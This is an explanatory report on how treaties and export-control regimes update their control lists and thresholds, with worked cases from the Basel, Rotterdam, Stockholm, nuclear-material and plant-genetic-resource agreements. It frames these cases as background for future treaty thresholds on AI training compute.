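# How international agreements on controlled technologies update their lists and thresholds

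## Why do agreements keep their lists apart from their main text?

International agreements on dangerous goods usually list the items they cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of toxic chemicals, the Montreal Protocol has annexes of gases that damage the ozone layer, and governments that coordinate their export controls keep long lists of machine tools, sensors and computers. Many entries also include a number, such as a concentration, a weight or a processing speed. The lists and numbers go out of date as chemists make new compounds and engineers make faster machines, so every such agreement needs a way to change them.

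Rules on artificial intelligence have begun to depend on a similar number, the compute threshold. This is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies to an AI model. A treaty that used a compute threshold would need a procedure for changing it. Such procedures have been used in older agreements for decades, with some discouraging results.

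Most drafters put the list in an annex (some agreements call it a schedule or control list), apart from the articles that set out what the parties must do, because the articles are very hard to change.

### The ordinary way to change a treaty

Changing a treaty's main text normally takes four steps. First, a party proposes new wording. Second, the parties meet and adopt it, which settles the text but does not yet bind anyone. Third, each government ratifies the new wording, often after a vote in its legislature, by depositing a formal document of consent with the depositary, the official or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Finally, the new wording enters into force, meaning it takes legal effect, usually a month or a few months after a required number of governments have ratified it.

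Negotiators can write their own version of these steps into a treaty. If they don't, the default rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, and that agreement follows the same rules as a new treaty. So by default, an international conference adopts the text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, and the text takes effect only once every negotiating state has consented to it. Under Article 40, all the contracting states must be notified of a proposal, and each has a right to join in the decision and the negotiation. Article 41 lets two or more parties modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. They may also do so if the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties keep their rights and carry no extra burden, and the change is compatible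 with the treaty's purpose.

Most of the trouble comes from Article 40(4), under which an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Suppose a treaty caps each party's exports of some chemical at 100 tonnes a year, and an amendment lowers the cap to 50. States A and B ratify the amendment, but state C does not. A and B now owe each other the cap of 50. The old treaty still governs between A and C, because it is the only one they share, so the cap between them is 100. If state D joins later, its cap is by default 50 towards A and B and 100 towards C. The parties now fall into two groups with different obligations, and C can lawfully continue exporting at levels that A and B have agreed to stop.

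### Two amendments that waited

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with guarding plutonium and uranium while they cross borders. Article 20, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), sets out how to amend it. Any party may propose an amendment, but a majority of the parties must request a conference, two thirds of all the parties must adopt the amendment there, and two thirds must then ratify it. The amendment takes effect thirty days later for the parties that have ratified it.

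Experts from the parties first met in 1999 to discuss whether the convention needed revising. Austria and 24 other states had a formal proposal circulated on 5 July 2004, according to the *Final Act* (2005) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the convention's depositary. A conference adopted the amendment on 8 July 2005, extending the convention to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. Nicaragua supplied the last ratification needed on 8 April 2016, according to the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*, and the amendment took effect a month later, ten years and ten months after its adoption. Bulgaria had ratified in March 2006 but had to wait until May 2016 for the amendment to take effect, as the IAEA's status list, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2024), shows.

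Part of the delay came from a rising ratification target. The amendment needed two thirds of the convention's parties, which meant 75 of the 112 parties that NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counted in 2005. New states kept joining the convention without joining the amendment, and by 2016 there were 152 parties and the target was 102. NTI's year-by-year list shows a seventy-fifth ratification no later than spring 2014, about two years before the amendment took effect. Some of those 75 were themselves newcomers, so a count limited to the parties of 2005 would have reached the target later. The rest of the delay came from slow domestic ratification. The United States, one of the original sponsors, ratified in July 2015, after Congress had passed the legislation. Some parties still have not joined the amendment. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* listed 165 parties to the convention in July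 2025, of which 138 had joined the amendment.

The Ban Amendment to the Basel Convention, which governs trade in hazardous waste, is a worse example. It forbids members of the European Union, members of the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and Liechtenstein from exporting hazardous waste to all other countries. The parties adopted it on 22 September 1995, and it took effect a little over 24 years later, on 5 December 2019.

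The parties to the Basel Convention could not agree on how to count acceptances of the Ban Amendment. The convention required acceptance by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them", which is close to meaningless if read literally. Down To Earth's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* attributes the whole delay to uncertainty over interpretation, though governments that simply did not ratify probably share the blame. The parties did not settle the question until 2011, when they decided to require three quarters of the states that had been parties at the time of the amendment's adoption, according to the Basel Convention's *Amendments* page. There were 87 such states, so the amendment needed 66 ratifications, and Croatia's ratification in September 2019 met that target, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent* (2019).

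The Basel Convention's Ban Amendment would still not be in force if its target had moved with the membership, as the nuclear amendment's did. The convention had 187 parties by 2019, so three quarters would have meant 141. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, lists only 104 parties to the amendment today.

The amendment's entry into force also did not bind all the states it was aimed at. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* named the large economies that had not ratified in 2019, among them Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Mexico. All six belong to the OECD, whose members' exports the ban covers. In line with Article 40(4), an OECD state that has not consented to the amendment has no duty under it to stop its exports, as the convention's secretariat confirms in its *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*.

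### What drafters gain from an annex

A treaty can make its annexes easier to amend than its main text, as the Basel Convention does. The parties adopt a change to an annex by the same vote as a change to the articles, but they don't have to ratify it. Each party has six months from the depositary's notice to declare that it cannot accept the change. The change then binds every party that has not done so.

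Norway used this route for plastic waste. It submitted its proposal in October 2018, and the parties adopted it in May 2019. The depositary sent out notice on 24 September 2019, and the change took effect on 24 March 2020 for every party except Canada, China and Turkey, which had declined it, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX to the Convention*. The process took seventeen months from proposal to legal effect, although the parties had agreed that the new entries would apply only from January 2021. The Basel Convention's *Proposed amendments* page lists one amendment to the main text over the convention's whole life, compared with annex changes adopted at three meetings since 2019, on plastic, electronic waste and the list of disposal operations.

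This comparison makes annexes look somewhat better than they should. The Ban Amendment created a new prohibition that several rich exporters disliked, while the plastics change mostly brought more waste under existing controls. A ban pushed through the annex procedure might have drawn many refusals. But this difference in subject matter is also why keeping lists apart from the main text works. A government that would insist on a fresh ratification for a new duty will often accept a longer list under duties its legislature has already approved. Some treaties restrict what their annexes may cover. The Waigani Convention, a Pacific treaty on hazardous waste, limits them to "scientific, technical and administrative matters", as quoted in *Automatic adoption mechanism* by SPREP, the Pacific's intergovernmental environment body.

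Moving a number into an annex makes it easier to change only if the annex has its own amendment procedure. The nuclear material convention's annexes set thresholds, such as the 500 kilograms of natural uranium above which a shipper must give advance notice. But Article 15 makes the annexes an integral part of the convention, and Article 20 has no separate procedure for amending them. To lower the threshold to 400 kilograms, two thirds of the parties would have to adopt the amendment and two thirds would have to ratify it, as in 2005.

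### Voting rules and binding rules

Two separate things decide how easily a list changes: how many parties must agree to adopt the change, and which parties it then binds.

An agreement might have twelve parties, eleven of which attend a meeting to vote on adding an item to the list. Eight favour adding it and three have no view.

- By **consensus**, the item goes on the list, because nobody formally objects.
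- By **unanimity**, it fails. Every party must vote in favour, so the three abstentions block it, and so does the empty chair.

If one of the three undecided parties now objects, consensus fails as well, because any one party can block it. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides requires consensus to add a chemical. A vote by **qualified majority**, which requires a set share above one half, still succeeds. Eight parties have voted yes and one no, so 89 per cent of those voting are in favour, which is enough for a two-thirds or three-quarters majority.

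Whether a majority is calculated from all parties or only from those voting can matter as much as the percentage required. "Present and voting" normally leaves out abstentions, as in Article XVII of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. If an agreement with twelve parties required three quarters of all of them, eight votes in favour would be one too few.

There are two common variants. Under a **double majority**, a proposal must win the vote in each of two groups as well as overall. If seven of the eight yes votes came from one group, and the other group split one against one, the proposal would fail. Under a **silence procedure**, a proposal is approved without a meeting if nobody objects before a deadline. Under all these rules, the old list is the deadlock default, meaning that it stays in force when the parties cannot agree on a change.

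To illustrate the binding rule, suppose a larger agreement, with 100 parties, has just adopted a change. Over the next few years, 40 parties ratify it, 3 reject it in writing, and 57 do nothing.

| Binding rule | How it works | Parties bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The change binds only the parties that expressly accept it | 40 at most |
| Opt-out | The change binds every party except those that reject it within a set period | 97 |
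| Automatic | The change binds every party once adopted | 100 |

The opt-in figure is a maximum because a treaty may also require, say, two thirds of the parties to accept a change before it binds anyone, and in this example no party would then be bound. The result depends on the 57 parties that take no action. Most governments that fail to ratify a technical change do not object to it but are occupied with other matters. Their inaction counts as refusal under opt-in and as acceptance under opt-out. Under opt-out, a state can therefore acquire an obligation by missing a deadline, which some governments regard as a poor substitute for consent. Automatic binding goes further and gives states no way to decline a change. The Montreal Protocol allows it for adjustments, meaning changes to the limits on substances it already covers.

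### Treaties and political arrangements

All of this assumes that the agreement is a treaty, which the Vienna Convention defines as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title. Some of the most detailed control lists belong to agreements that are not treaties in this sense. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, is a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members agree on a common list, and each then writes it into its own export regulations.

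Changes to such a political arrangement need no ratification, so they can enter national law as fast as a ministry can issue a regulation, though members may adopt the same change in different years. Treaties usually also need national law before customs officers can act on them. However, under the Vienna Convention a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, whereas a member of a political arrangement that fails to act breaks a political commitment but no law. Some members can also act before the rest by adopting the same control in parallel, which is called a plurilateral control.

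### Six questions for comparing procedures

Agreements combine these parts in many ways and use different terms for similar arrangements. Six questions can be used to compare them: who proposes a change, who assesses it, who decides, by what vote, whom the change binds, and how soon. For the two tracks of the Basel Convention, the answers are nearly the same up to the vote. The tracks differ mainly in whom the change binds and how soon, which accounts for the 24 years.

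| Question | Main text (Article 17) | Annexes (Article 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Any party | Any party |
| Who assesses? | The parties themselves | The parties themselves, taking account of scientific and technical considerations |
| Who decides? | The Conference of the Parties | The Conference of the Parties |
| By what vote? | Consensus or, as a last resort, three quarters of those present and voting | The same |
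| Whom does it bind? | Parties that ratify (opt-in) | All parties except those that refuse within six months (opt-out) |
| How soon? | Ninety days after three quarters of the parties at the time of adoption have accepted; 24 years for the Ban Amendment | Six months after the depositary's notice; under eleven months from adoption for plastic waste |

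## What happens when every party must agree to add an item?

The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides lists chemicals in Annex III, which its 167 parties can change only by consensus, so any one of them can keep a chemical off the list. In Geneva in spring 2025, the parties listed two of ten recommended chemicals, the pesticide carbosulfan and a strong formulation of another pesticide, fenthion. They put off the other eight, according to *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a summary by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. One of the eight, chrysotile asbestos, has been pending since 2006.

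### What a listing does

Listing a chemical does not ban it but starts a procedure called prior informed consent, set out in Articles 10 and 11 of the text published by the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat (2014). Each party has nine months to say whether it will accept imports of the chemical, refuse them, or accept them on conditions. Exporting countries must then make their companies follow that decision. A party that refuses imports must refuse them from every country and stop making the chemical for its own market, so it can't use the procedure to protect a domestic manufacturer.

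A country that wants to keep importing the chemical can say yes. The procedure mainly helps governments that lack the staff to assess chemicals themselves. They learn what other countries have banned and why, and if they refuse a chemical, exporting governments must enforce that decision.

Importing countries have much less protection when a chemical is not listed. Article 12 requires an exporting country to notify the importing government before exporting the chemical, but only if the exporting country has banned it at home.

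### From a national ban to Annex III

The weedkiller paraquat shows how long the process takes even before anyone objects. It starts when a government bans or severely restricts a chemical. Under Article 5, that government has 90 days to notify the secretariat, which has six months to check that the notification is complete. The process continues only after a second complete notification arrives from a different region.

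The notifications then go to the Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts chosen by governments. The committee does not carry out its own risk assessment. It checks the national bans against the criteria in Annex II:

- The government acted to protect human health or the environment.
- It relied on a risk evaluation that used recognised scientific methods and reflected conditions in its own country.
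- The ban has a broad enough basis to matter elsewhere. The committee considers whether the ban reduced use and risk, whether the reasons for it apply only in a small area, and whether anyone still trades the chemical internationally.
- Deliberate misuse of the chemical is not a sufficient reason to list it.

The committee tries to agree by consensus, but Article 18 allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. In 2022 it recommended listing paraquat, and in 2023 it approved the guidance document that must accompany a listing. The conference first considered the recommendation in 2025, according to the draft report of that meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025).

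Pesticide formulations, meaning products of a particular type and strength, also have a shorter route. Under Article 6, a single developing country that has had problems with a formulation can propose it, and the committee applies separate criteria in Annex IV. The fenthion listing covers a formulation of this kind.

Article 22(5) requires the conference to decide by consensus and does not provide for a vote if consensus fails. If no party objects, the listing takes effect for all parties, without ratification, on a date the conference chooses. In two cases, this last step took only about four months. Listings from May 2015 took effect on 15 September that year (Government of Canada, *Amendments to Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention*, 2015), and listings from June 2022 took effect for Canada on 22 October (Government of Canada, 2022).

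Annex III is the only annex that requires every party to agree before an item is added. For the other annexes, three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt a change, and a party that cannot accept it has a year to opt out. Under Annex III, any party can block a listing, but no party can opt out once the conference has adopted it.

### The eight that remain unlisted

The table shows the position at the close of the 2025 conference, based on accounts by Earth Negotiations Bulletin and the Rotterdam Convention. The parties will not meet again until 2027.

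| Item | Before the conference since | Conferences without agreement | Opponents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | 2006 | 10 | Six parties, not named |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | 2013 | 7 | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Acetochlor (weedkiller) | 2019 | 4 | Several parties, not named |
| Iprodione (fungicide) | 2023 | 2 | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
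| Chlorpyrifos (insecticide) | 2025 | 1 | Russia; others spoke against it earlier in the meeting |
| Mercury | 2025 | 1 | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide (fumigant) | 2025 | 1 | Iran, Russia; India had reservations |
| Paraquat | 2025 | 1 | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |

Half of these items had failed only once, so it is too early to call them permanently blocked. But the list of failures is growing. The conference listed one of seven recommended chemicals in 2023 and two of ten in 2025. More candidates are coming, since the committee planned to examine 24 new notifications on ten chemicals at its next meeting.

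Nine countries account for all the named opposition in the table, apart from India's reservation. Argentina or Russia was among the opponents of every item whose opponents are known. Persuading both countries would have allowed at most one of these items, chlorpyrifos, to be added, because each of the other five had at least one other opponent.

Chrysotile shows why counting objectors can mislead. It is a form of asbestos used mainly in roofing, boards and pipes. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the listing criteria, but the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page records that the listing was postponed at every conference from 2008 to 2023. In 2011 Canada was the only objector, according to the law firm Worthington & Caron, and in 2012 it announced that it would stop objecting. But in 2013 seven countries (Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, Vietnam and India)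 blocked the listing, as a campaigner in the room recorded in the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention 2013* (2013).

Some of the seven may have changed their minds in between, but more likely they had no need to speak in 2011. Under consensus, one objection is enough to block a proposal, so other governments that oppose it can stay silent and let the objector take the blame.

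The group of objectors has changed several times since. The campaign group ROCA (2015) named four: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe. India and Syria joined them in 2017, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. By 2019 Venezuela, Pakistan, Iran and Cuba had brought the total to ten. That count comes from a press release by a supporter of the objectors, the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile". The release, *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), thanked the ten for their "consolidated position".

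Opposition to paraquat formulations has also grown. Environics India reported two objectors in 2019, Guatemala and Indonesia, compared with six in 2025.

The two pesticides listed in 2025 had also waited years. The parties agreed in 2015 that the fenthion formulation met the criteria, and in 2017 that carbosulfan did. In 2019 Sudan, Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda opposed fenthion, and Kenya and India opposed carbosulfan, according to Environics India. In 2025 nobody opposed either. Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggests that countries using these two pesticides had blocked them, whereas countries producing the chemicals are holding up almost all the rest. This fits chrysotile, since Russia supplies about half the world's output. It fits paraquat less well, because delegates who opposed listing it spoke mostly about weeds and farm incomes.

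### The objectors' reasons

Delegates most often cited farm use in 2025. They said that paraquat controls weeds that resist other products, that chlorpyrifos protects crops from locusts and termites, and that no affordable substitute exists. One delegate said that iprodione was the only approved treatment in his country for several major plant diseases.

Supporters replied that a listing would let those countries keep importing the chemical. Several governments accepted this argument for chemicals that their own farmers use. One delegate said that farmers in his country used the paraquat formulations but that he did not object to listing them. The supporters' reply fully answers the legal question, since a party can consent to imports on the day the listing takes effect.

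The objectors' better argument is that a listing can hurt farmers because of how others use the list. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) treats every pesticide in Annex III as highly hazardous under its code of conduct, and a separate global framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina and others also said that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, which shuts their farmers out of some markets. On this view, even if a country consents to imports, its farmers may pay more for the chemical or be unable to sell what they grow with it.

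Supporters pointed to a study on the convention's website that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. Observers added that the main certification bodies had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous without waiting for a listing. The second reply is stronger because it suggests that blocking a listing gains exporters little, while an inconclusive study doesn't show that there is no effect. The link to the FAO's code certainly exists. Once other bodies use a list, adding an item has consequences that the original parties never agreed to, and some parties will resist additions they might otherwise have accepted.

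Some objectors disputed the science. One delegate said the case against the paraquat formulations rested on outdated products and on workers who had not worn protective equipment properly. Brazil complained that the committee recommends chemicals on the basis of national bans that "clearly lack in quality". One reply was that the convention requires the committee only to check those bans against its criteria, not to carry out a full scientific assessment. Under Annex IV, the committee must also consider how people commonly use the formulations and whether poorer countries can realistically apply the necessary precautions, so if farm workers in hot countries tend not to wear protective equipment, that counts in favour of listing.

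Doubts about the criteria cannot explain the longest delays, because the parties had agreed that chrysotile, the paraquat formulations and acetochlor met every requirement and still failed to list them. In 2025, the named opponents of listing the five newer items denied that those items met the criteria. They may have believed this, but it is also a more comfortable position than conceding that the items qualify and blocking them anyway.

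Overlap with other treaties was the main issue for mercury and methyl bromide, which the Minamata Convention and the Montreal Protocol already control. Some delegates feared that listing them would duplicate paperwork or interfere with uses of methyl bromide that the Montreal Protocol permits. Supporters of listing thought the information it provides would complement those controls, and the European Union offered wording to connect the two sets of rules on mercury. The failure to list chlorpyrifos is harder to defend on these grounds. The parties to the Stockholm Convention had agreed to eliminate it only days earlier, but the Rotterdam parties could not agree on a listing that would inform importers about it.

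Objectors can also limit the discussion. When supporters wanted to send acetochlor to a smaller negotiating group, several parties refused, and the conference postponed the matter the same day.

One exporting region has partly worked around the deadlock. A delegate speaking for a group of countries said his region already asks every importing country for explicit consent before it ships chlorpyrifos. Article 15 allows parties to be stricter than the convention requires, but importers get this protection only when the exporter chooses to offer it.

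### Attempts to allow a vote

At the 2023 conference, after six chemicals had failed to be listed, the parties considered a proposal for a second list, Annex VIII. A brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023) describes how it would have worked. If the committee recommended a chemical and the conference could not agree to add it to Annex III, the parties that had accepted the reform could add it to Annex VIII instead, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters vote. The consent procedure would then apply among those parties.

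The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. More than a quarter of the parties voting must have opposed it, which is almost certainly more governments than have objected to any single chemical. Some may have disliked having two lists with different memberships. Others presumably wanted to keep a veto they had not yet used.

Even a successful vote would not have been enough on its own, because the consensus rule is in Article 22, part of the convention's main text. Under Article 21, changing an article requires consensus or, as a last resort, the votes of three quarters of the parties present and voting. At least three quarters of all the parties, or 126 of 167, must then ratify the change. Article 21 is also unclear about whether to count the parties at the time of adoption or later, and the same gap delayed the Basel Convention's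 Ban Amendment.

Under Article 22, parties can create a new annex by a three-quarters vote, without ratification, and it binds every party that does not opt out within a year. But an annex tied to an amendment of the articles cannot take effect before that amendment does. Annex VIII needed changes to Articles 7, 10, 11 and 22, so it would have had to wait for those changes to be ratified.

The separate list was a sensible response to another difficulty. If the parties had replaced consensus with a vote in Article 22, and 130 of them had ratified the change, the other 37 would still have been entitled to the old rule, so a majority could not have bound them to a listing they opposed. A second list would have let the 130 go ahead among themselves. But it would not have bound the parties that stayed out, which would probably have included the main producers. If Russia had not ratified, it would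 have had no duty to make its asbestos companies respect another country's refusal to import the mineral.

None of the proposals that Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports from the 2025 conference would have introduced a vote. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness and a review of the FAO rule that classifies every listed pesticide as highly hazardous. The European Union opposed the new committee and preferred to ask certification bodies how they use the list. Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item from the agenda if it was still unresolved after three ordinary meetings, but withdrew the proposal. The change would have turned a long deadlock into a permanent rejection. If it had applied from the start, carbosulfan and fenthion would have been dropped before the parties agreed to list them.

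The parties finally agreed on modest steps. They asked for more training for committee members, a translated handbook, and information on how farming standards use the convention. They also invited experts from the FAO and the World Health Organization to discuss the rule on highly hazardous pesticides, "as appropriate".

### The plant treaty's crop list

Listing a crop under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, makes access to its seed easier, whereas a Rotterdam listing adds a control. The treaty's Annex I names 64 crops and forage plants whose seeds and other breeding material the parties share through a common system. Plant breeders can obtain seed of these crops under a standard contract. For other crops, they must follow the rules of the country that holds the material, as the advocacy group Third World Network explains.

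In return, breeders are supposed to pay into a fund that supports farming projects. A company that sells a new variety and restricts others from using it in research pays 0.77 per cent of its sales, or can choose to pay 0.5 per cent on all its sales of that species. Little money has come in this way. Spain, speaking for the European group, said in 2025 that compulsory payments by users made up only 2 per cent of contributions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025).

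The parties began negotiating a reform in 2013. By 2019 a working group had a tentative compromise that would extend Annex I to all food and farming plants in public collections, with exemptions for a limited number of native species. But the treaty's Governing Body, which decides by consensus, failed to agree on the wider package that November. It returned to the same draft in 2023. The European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2025) shows that the European Union still wanted the broadest possible list.

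The Governing Body met again in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025, after twelve years of talks and fourteen working-group meetings. Most developing countries, citing national sovereignty, were uneasy about opening all their plant resources to the system. They also wanted companies to pay for using digital sequence information, meaning genetic data that a breeder can use without handling the seed. Many developed countries opposed including that in the contract.

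On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed a compromise. The parties would adopt a new standard contract at once and leave the payment rates and the change to Annex I for the next session. India, speaking for developing countries in Asia, rejected the contract, as did the Latin American, Caribbean and Near East groups, and Uganda objected for Africa. They complained that the text had arrived late, in English only, after closed talks. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), in *Seed Treaty*, a report for Third World Network, described the offer as clearly favouring developed countries. Switzerland, Norway, the United States, Canada, South Korea and several members of the European Union supported it. After trying several softer wordings, Kopše accepted there was no consensus and closed the discussion. The meeting's report only notes his proposal, and Annex I still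 has the 64 entries negotiated for the original treaty.

A voting rule would probably not have saved this reform. The opposition came from four regional groups, not a handful of exporters, and a three-quarters majority looks unattainable. The parties had also tied the crop list to payments and genetic data, so they could not expand the list until they settled both. Consensus encourages packages like this because every government needs a reason not to object, but a dispute about the contract can then delay a change to the list for years.

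## How do majority votes and opt-outs get round a single objector?

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly, build up in living tissue and travel far from their source. Parties must stop making and using any chemical listed in its Annex A, apart from exempted uses, a much heavier duty than a Rotterdam listing imposes. The Stockholm list has still grown from 12 chemicals to 37, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025), and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the parties have never overturned a recommendation from their expert committee.

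Agreements can get round a single objector by letting a large majority outvote the last few objectors and letting a government that loses the vote opt out of the result. The Montreal Protocol and the main UN drug treaty go further, because their decisions bind even the governments that voted against them.

### How a chemical reaches the Stockholm list

Any party may propose a chemical. The proposal goes to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, whose members are experts chosen by governments. Under Article 8 of the convention, in the text reproduced by InforMEA, the committee works through three stages:

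1. It screens the proposal against the criteria in Annex D, to see whether the chemical has the characteristics of a persistent organic pollutant.
2. It writes a risk profile, following Annex E, and decides whether the chemical is likely to travel far enough and do enough harm to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
3. It evaluates possible controls, following Annex F, including their costs and the available alternatives. It then recommends whether the parties should consider listing the chemical.

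Rotterdam's committee checks bans that governments have already imposed, whereas the Stockholm committee makes its own assessment. Stockholm's approach leaves a later objector less room to complain about poor evidence, but it can take a very long time. The committee reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a widely used group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before recommending them for listing, and no voting rule at the final meeting would have shortened that review.

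A single expert cannot block a recommendation on a chemical, because two thirds of the members voting can adopt it if consensus fails. If the committee sets a proposal aside, the party that proposed it can resubmit it. If the committee rejects it again, that party can ask the conference to overrule the committee.

The conference must also try for consensus first. As a last resort, three quarters of the parties voting yes or no can adopt the listing. The European Union votes on behalf of its members, so 185 states have a vote. If all of them voted, 47 could block a chemical. If only 96 voted, 25 could.

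The treaty explicitly provides for this vote, which matters because the parties have never settled their general rules on voting. The treaty also required them to set up a procedure for dealing with non-compliance, but it did not provide for a fallback vote on that procedure. They began discussing the procedure at their first conference, soon after the treaty took effect in 2004, and did not agree on it until 2023.

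Changing the review criteria is much harder than adding a chemical. The parties can amend Annexes D, E and F only by consensus, and a change then binds everyone. So a majority can add a chemical but cannot lower the standard that chemicals must meet, which probably makes the vote easier for reluctant governments to accept. But one party could also keep an outdated test in place. The United Nations' depositary record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, shows eight rounds of changes to the lists of chemicals between 2009 and 2023 but none to the criteria.

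### The vote India lost

The parties first used their right to vote in 2015, on whether to list pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative. India had repeatedly blocked the listing and questioned the science, although it had taken part in the committee's work. Switzerland then called for a vote, which the Council of the European Union (2015) described as the convention's first departure from consensus.

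Two EnviroNews Nigeria reports give different counts for the vote on listing pentachlorophenol. *Toxic pesticide pentachlorophenol banned globally* gives 94 in favour and two against, while *Triple Cops* gives 90 in favour, two against and eight abstentions. On either count, excluding abstentions, about 98 per cent of votes were in favour, far more than the proposal needed. The listing still allowed the chemical to be produced and used for utility poles and their cross-arms.

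But the vote did not bind India. Article 25(4) allows a state to declare, when it joins the convention, that new listings will bind it only if it expressly accepts them, and India had done so. In December 2020 it accepted one of the three listings adopted in 2015, hexachlorobutadiene. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annexes A And C to the Stockholm Convention* (2015) identifies that listing by its decision number. As of early 2026, the United Nations record showed no Indian acceptance of the pentachlorophenol listing. Canada, which made the same declaration, has accepted the other two listings from 2015 but not pentachlorophenol.

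The vote still let the other parties go ahead. India can go on making pentachlorophenol for its own market, but its trade with parties that accepted the listing is restricted. Under Article 3, a party that has not accepted a listing counts as a non-party for that chemical. Other parties may sell it the chemical only if it certifies each year what it will use the chemical for and promises to limit the harm. Once no party has an exemption left, they may sell it the chemical only for disposal.

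A vote can also fail because too many delegates have gone home. On the last day of the 2025 meetings, Russia and Belarus were blocking their region's nominations for various posts, and the dispute came to a vote in the Basel conference. Russia asked for a quorum check, which found too few parties present. The Council of the European Union says the episode left 16 posts unfilled across the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions. The region's nominees included two for the Stockholm review committee.

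### Who stays out, and for how long

Under the Stockholm Convention, a new listing takes effect for most parties one year after the depositary's notice unless they opt out within that year, according to the convention's secretariat. They can withdraw an opt-out at any time. Eighteen states, including China, India, Russia, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Argentina, have kept an opt-in rule, so a new listing binds them only if they accept it. Some of these states are among the world's largest chemical producers, which leaves a large gap in the convention's coverage.

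The first additions to the list, nine decisions adopted in 2009, show how slowly opt-in can work. They took effect for most parties in August 2010. Canada accepted them within five months of that date, but China took until December 2013. Russia accepted four of the nine in December 2016, and India accepted five in December 2020. The depositary has no record of Australia accepting any listing adopted since the convention began.

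In practice, governments have mostly used the opt-out to get more time. The European Union opted out of the 2013 listing of the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane because its own legislation was not ready, and accepted it in April 2016. New Zealand opted out of the 2009 and 2013 listings and accepted both in December 2016. Japan opted out of two listings from 2019, then accepted one in 2023 and the other in 2025. Every government that opted out of a listing adopted before 2022 has since withdrawn its notice.

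This is some evidence, though not proof, that the default matters. States that chose opt-in when they joined may already have been more reluctant, or their constitutions may require the legislature to approve each change. Bahrain's declaration, for instance, refers to its constitutional rules.

### Exemptions and the reopening of UV-328

A listing in Annex A can include exemptions for particular uses. A party registers for the ones it needs, and its registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect. The conference can extend it for up to five more years. Once no party is registered for an exemption, no party can register for it again.

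Ending an exemption unless the parties agree to extend it is a good way to write an exception, because the user has to persuade everyone else that it still needs the chemical. In 2025, South Korea asked for more time to use firefighting foams containing two listed chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, and the conference gave it four years, to June 2030. The Council of the European Union called this the convention's first extension of an exemption, though PAN International's *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties* records an earlier one for India's production of DDT.

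Governments can ask for exemptions at the conference itself, after the committee has finished its work. The 2025 draft listing of chlorpyrifos had 14 farming exemptions, 11 of which went beyond the committee's proposal, according to *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025). They covered pests of crops from cotton to onions. Other parties replied that countries with similar farming conditions had already banned the pesticide. For medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in plastics and metalworking, some of the agreed exemptions can last until 2041. The European Union asked other parties to stop requesting exemptions so late, but an observer pointed out that the EU had itself sought exemptions for defence uses.

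The listing of UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, caused a different problem because the request came after the decision. During the committee's review, the airline industry said it was already replacing the chemical in sealing tape and adhesives. The parties listed it in 2023 without an exemption for aircraft, and it then turned up in nearly 4,000 planes due for delivery to more than 60 countries. Each plane contained only eight or nine grams, but a country could have broken the convention by accepting one.

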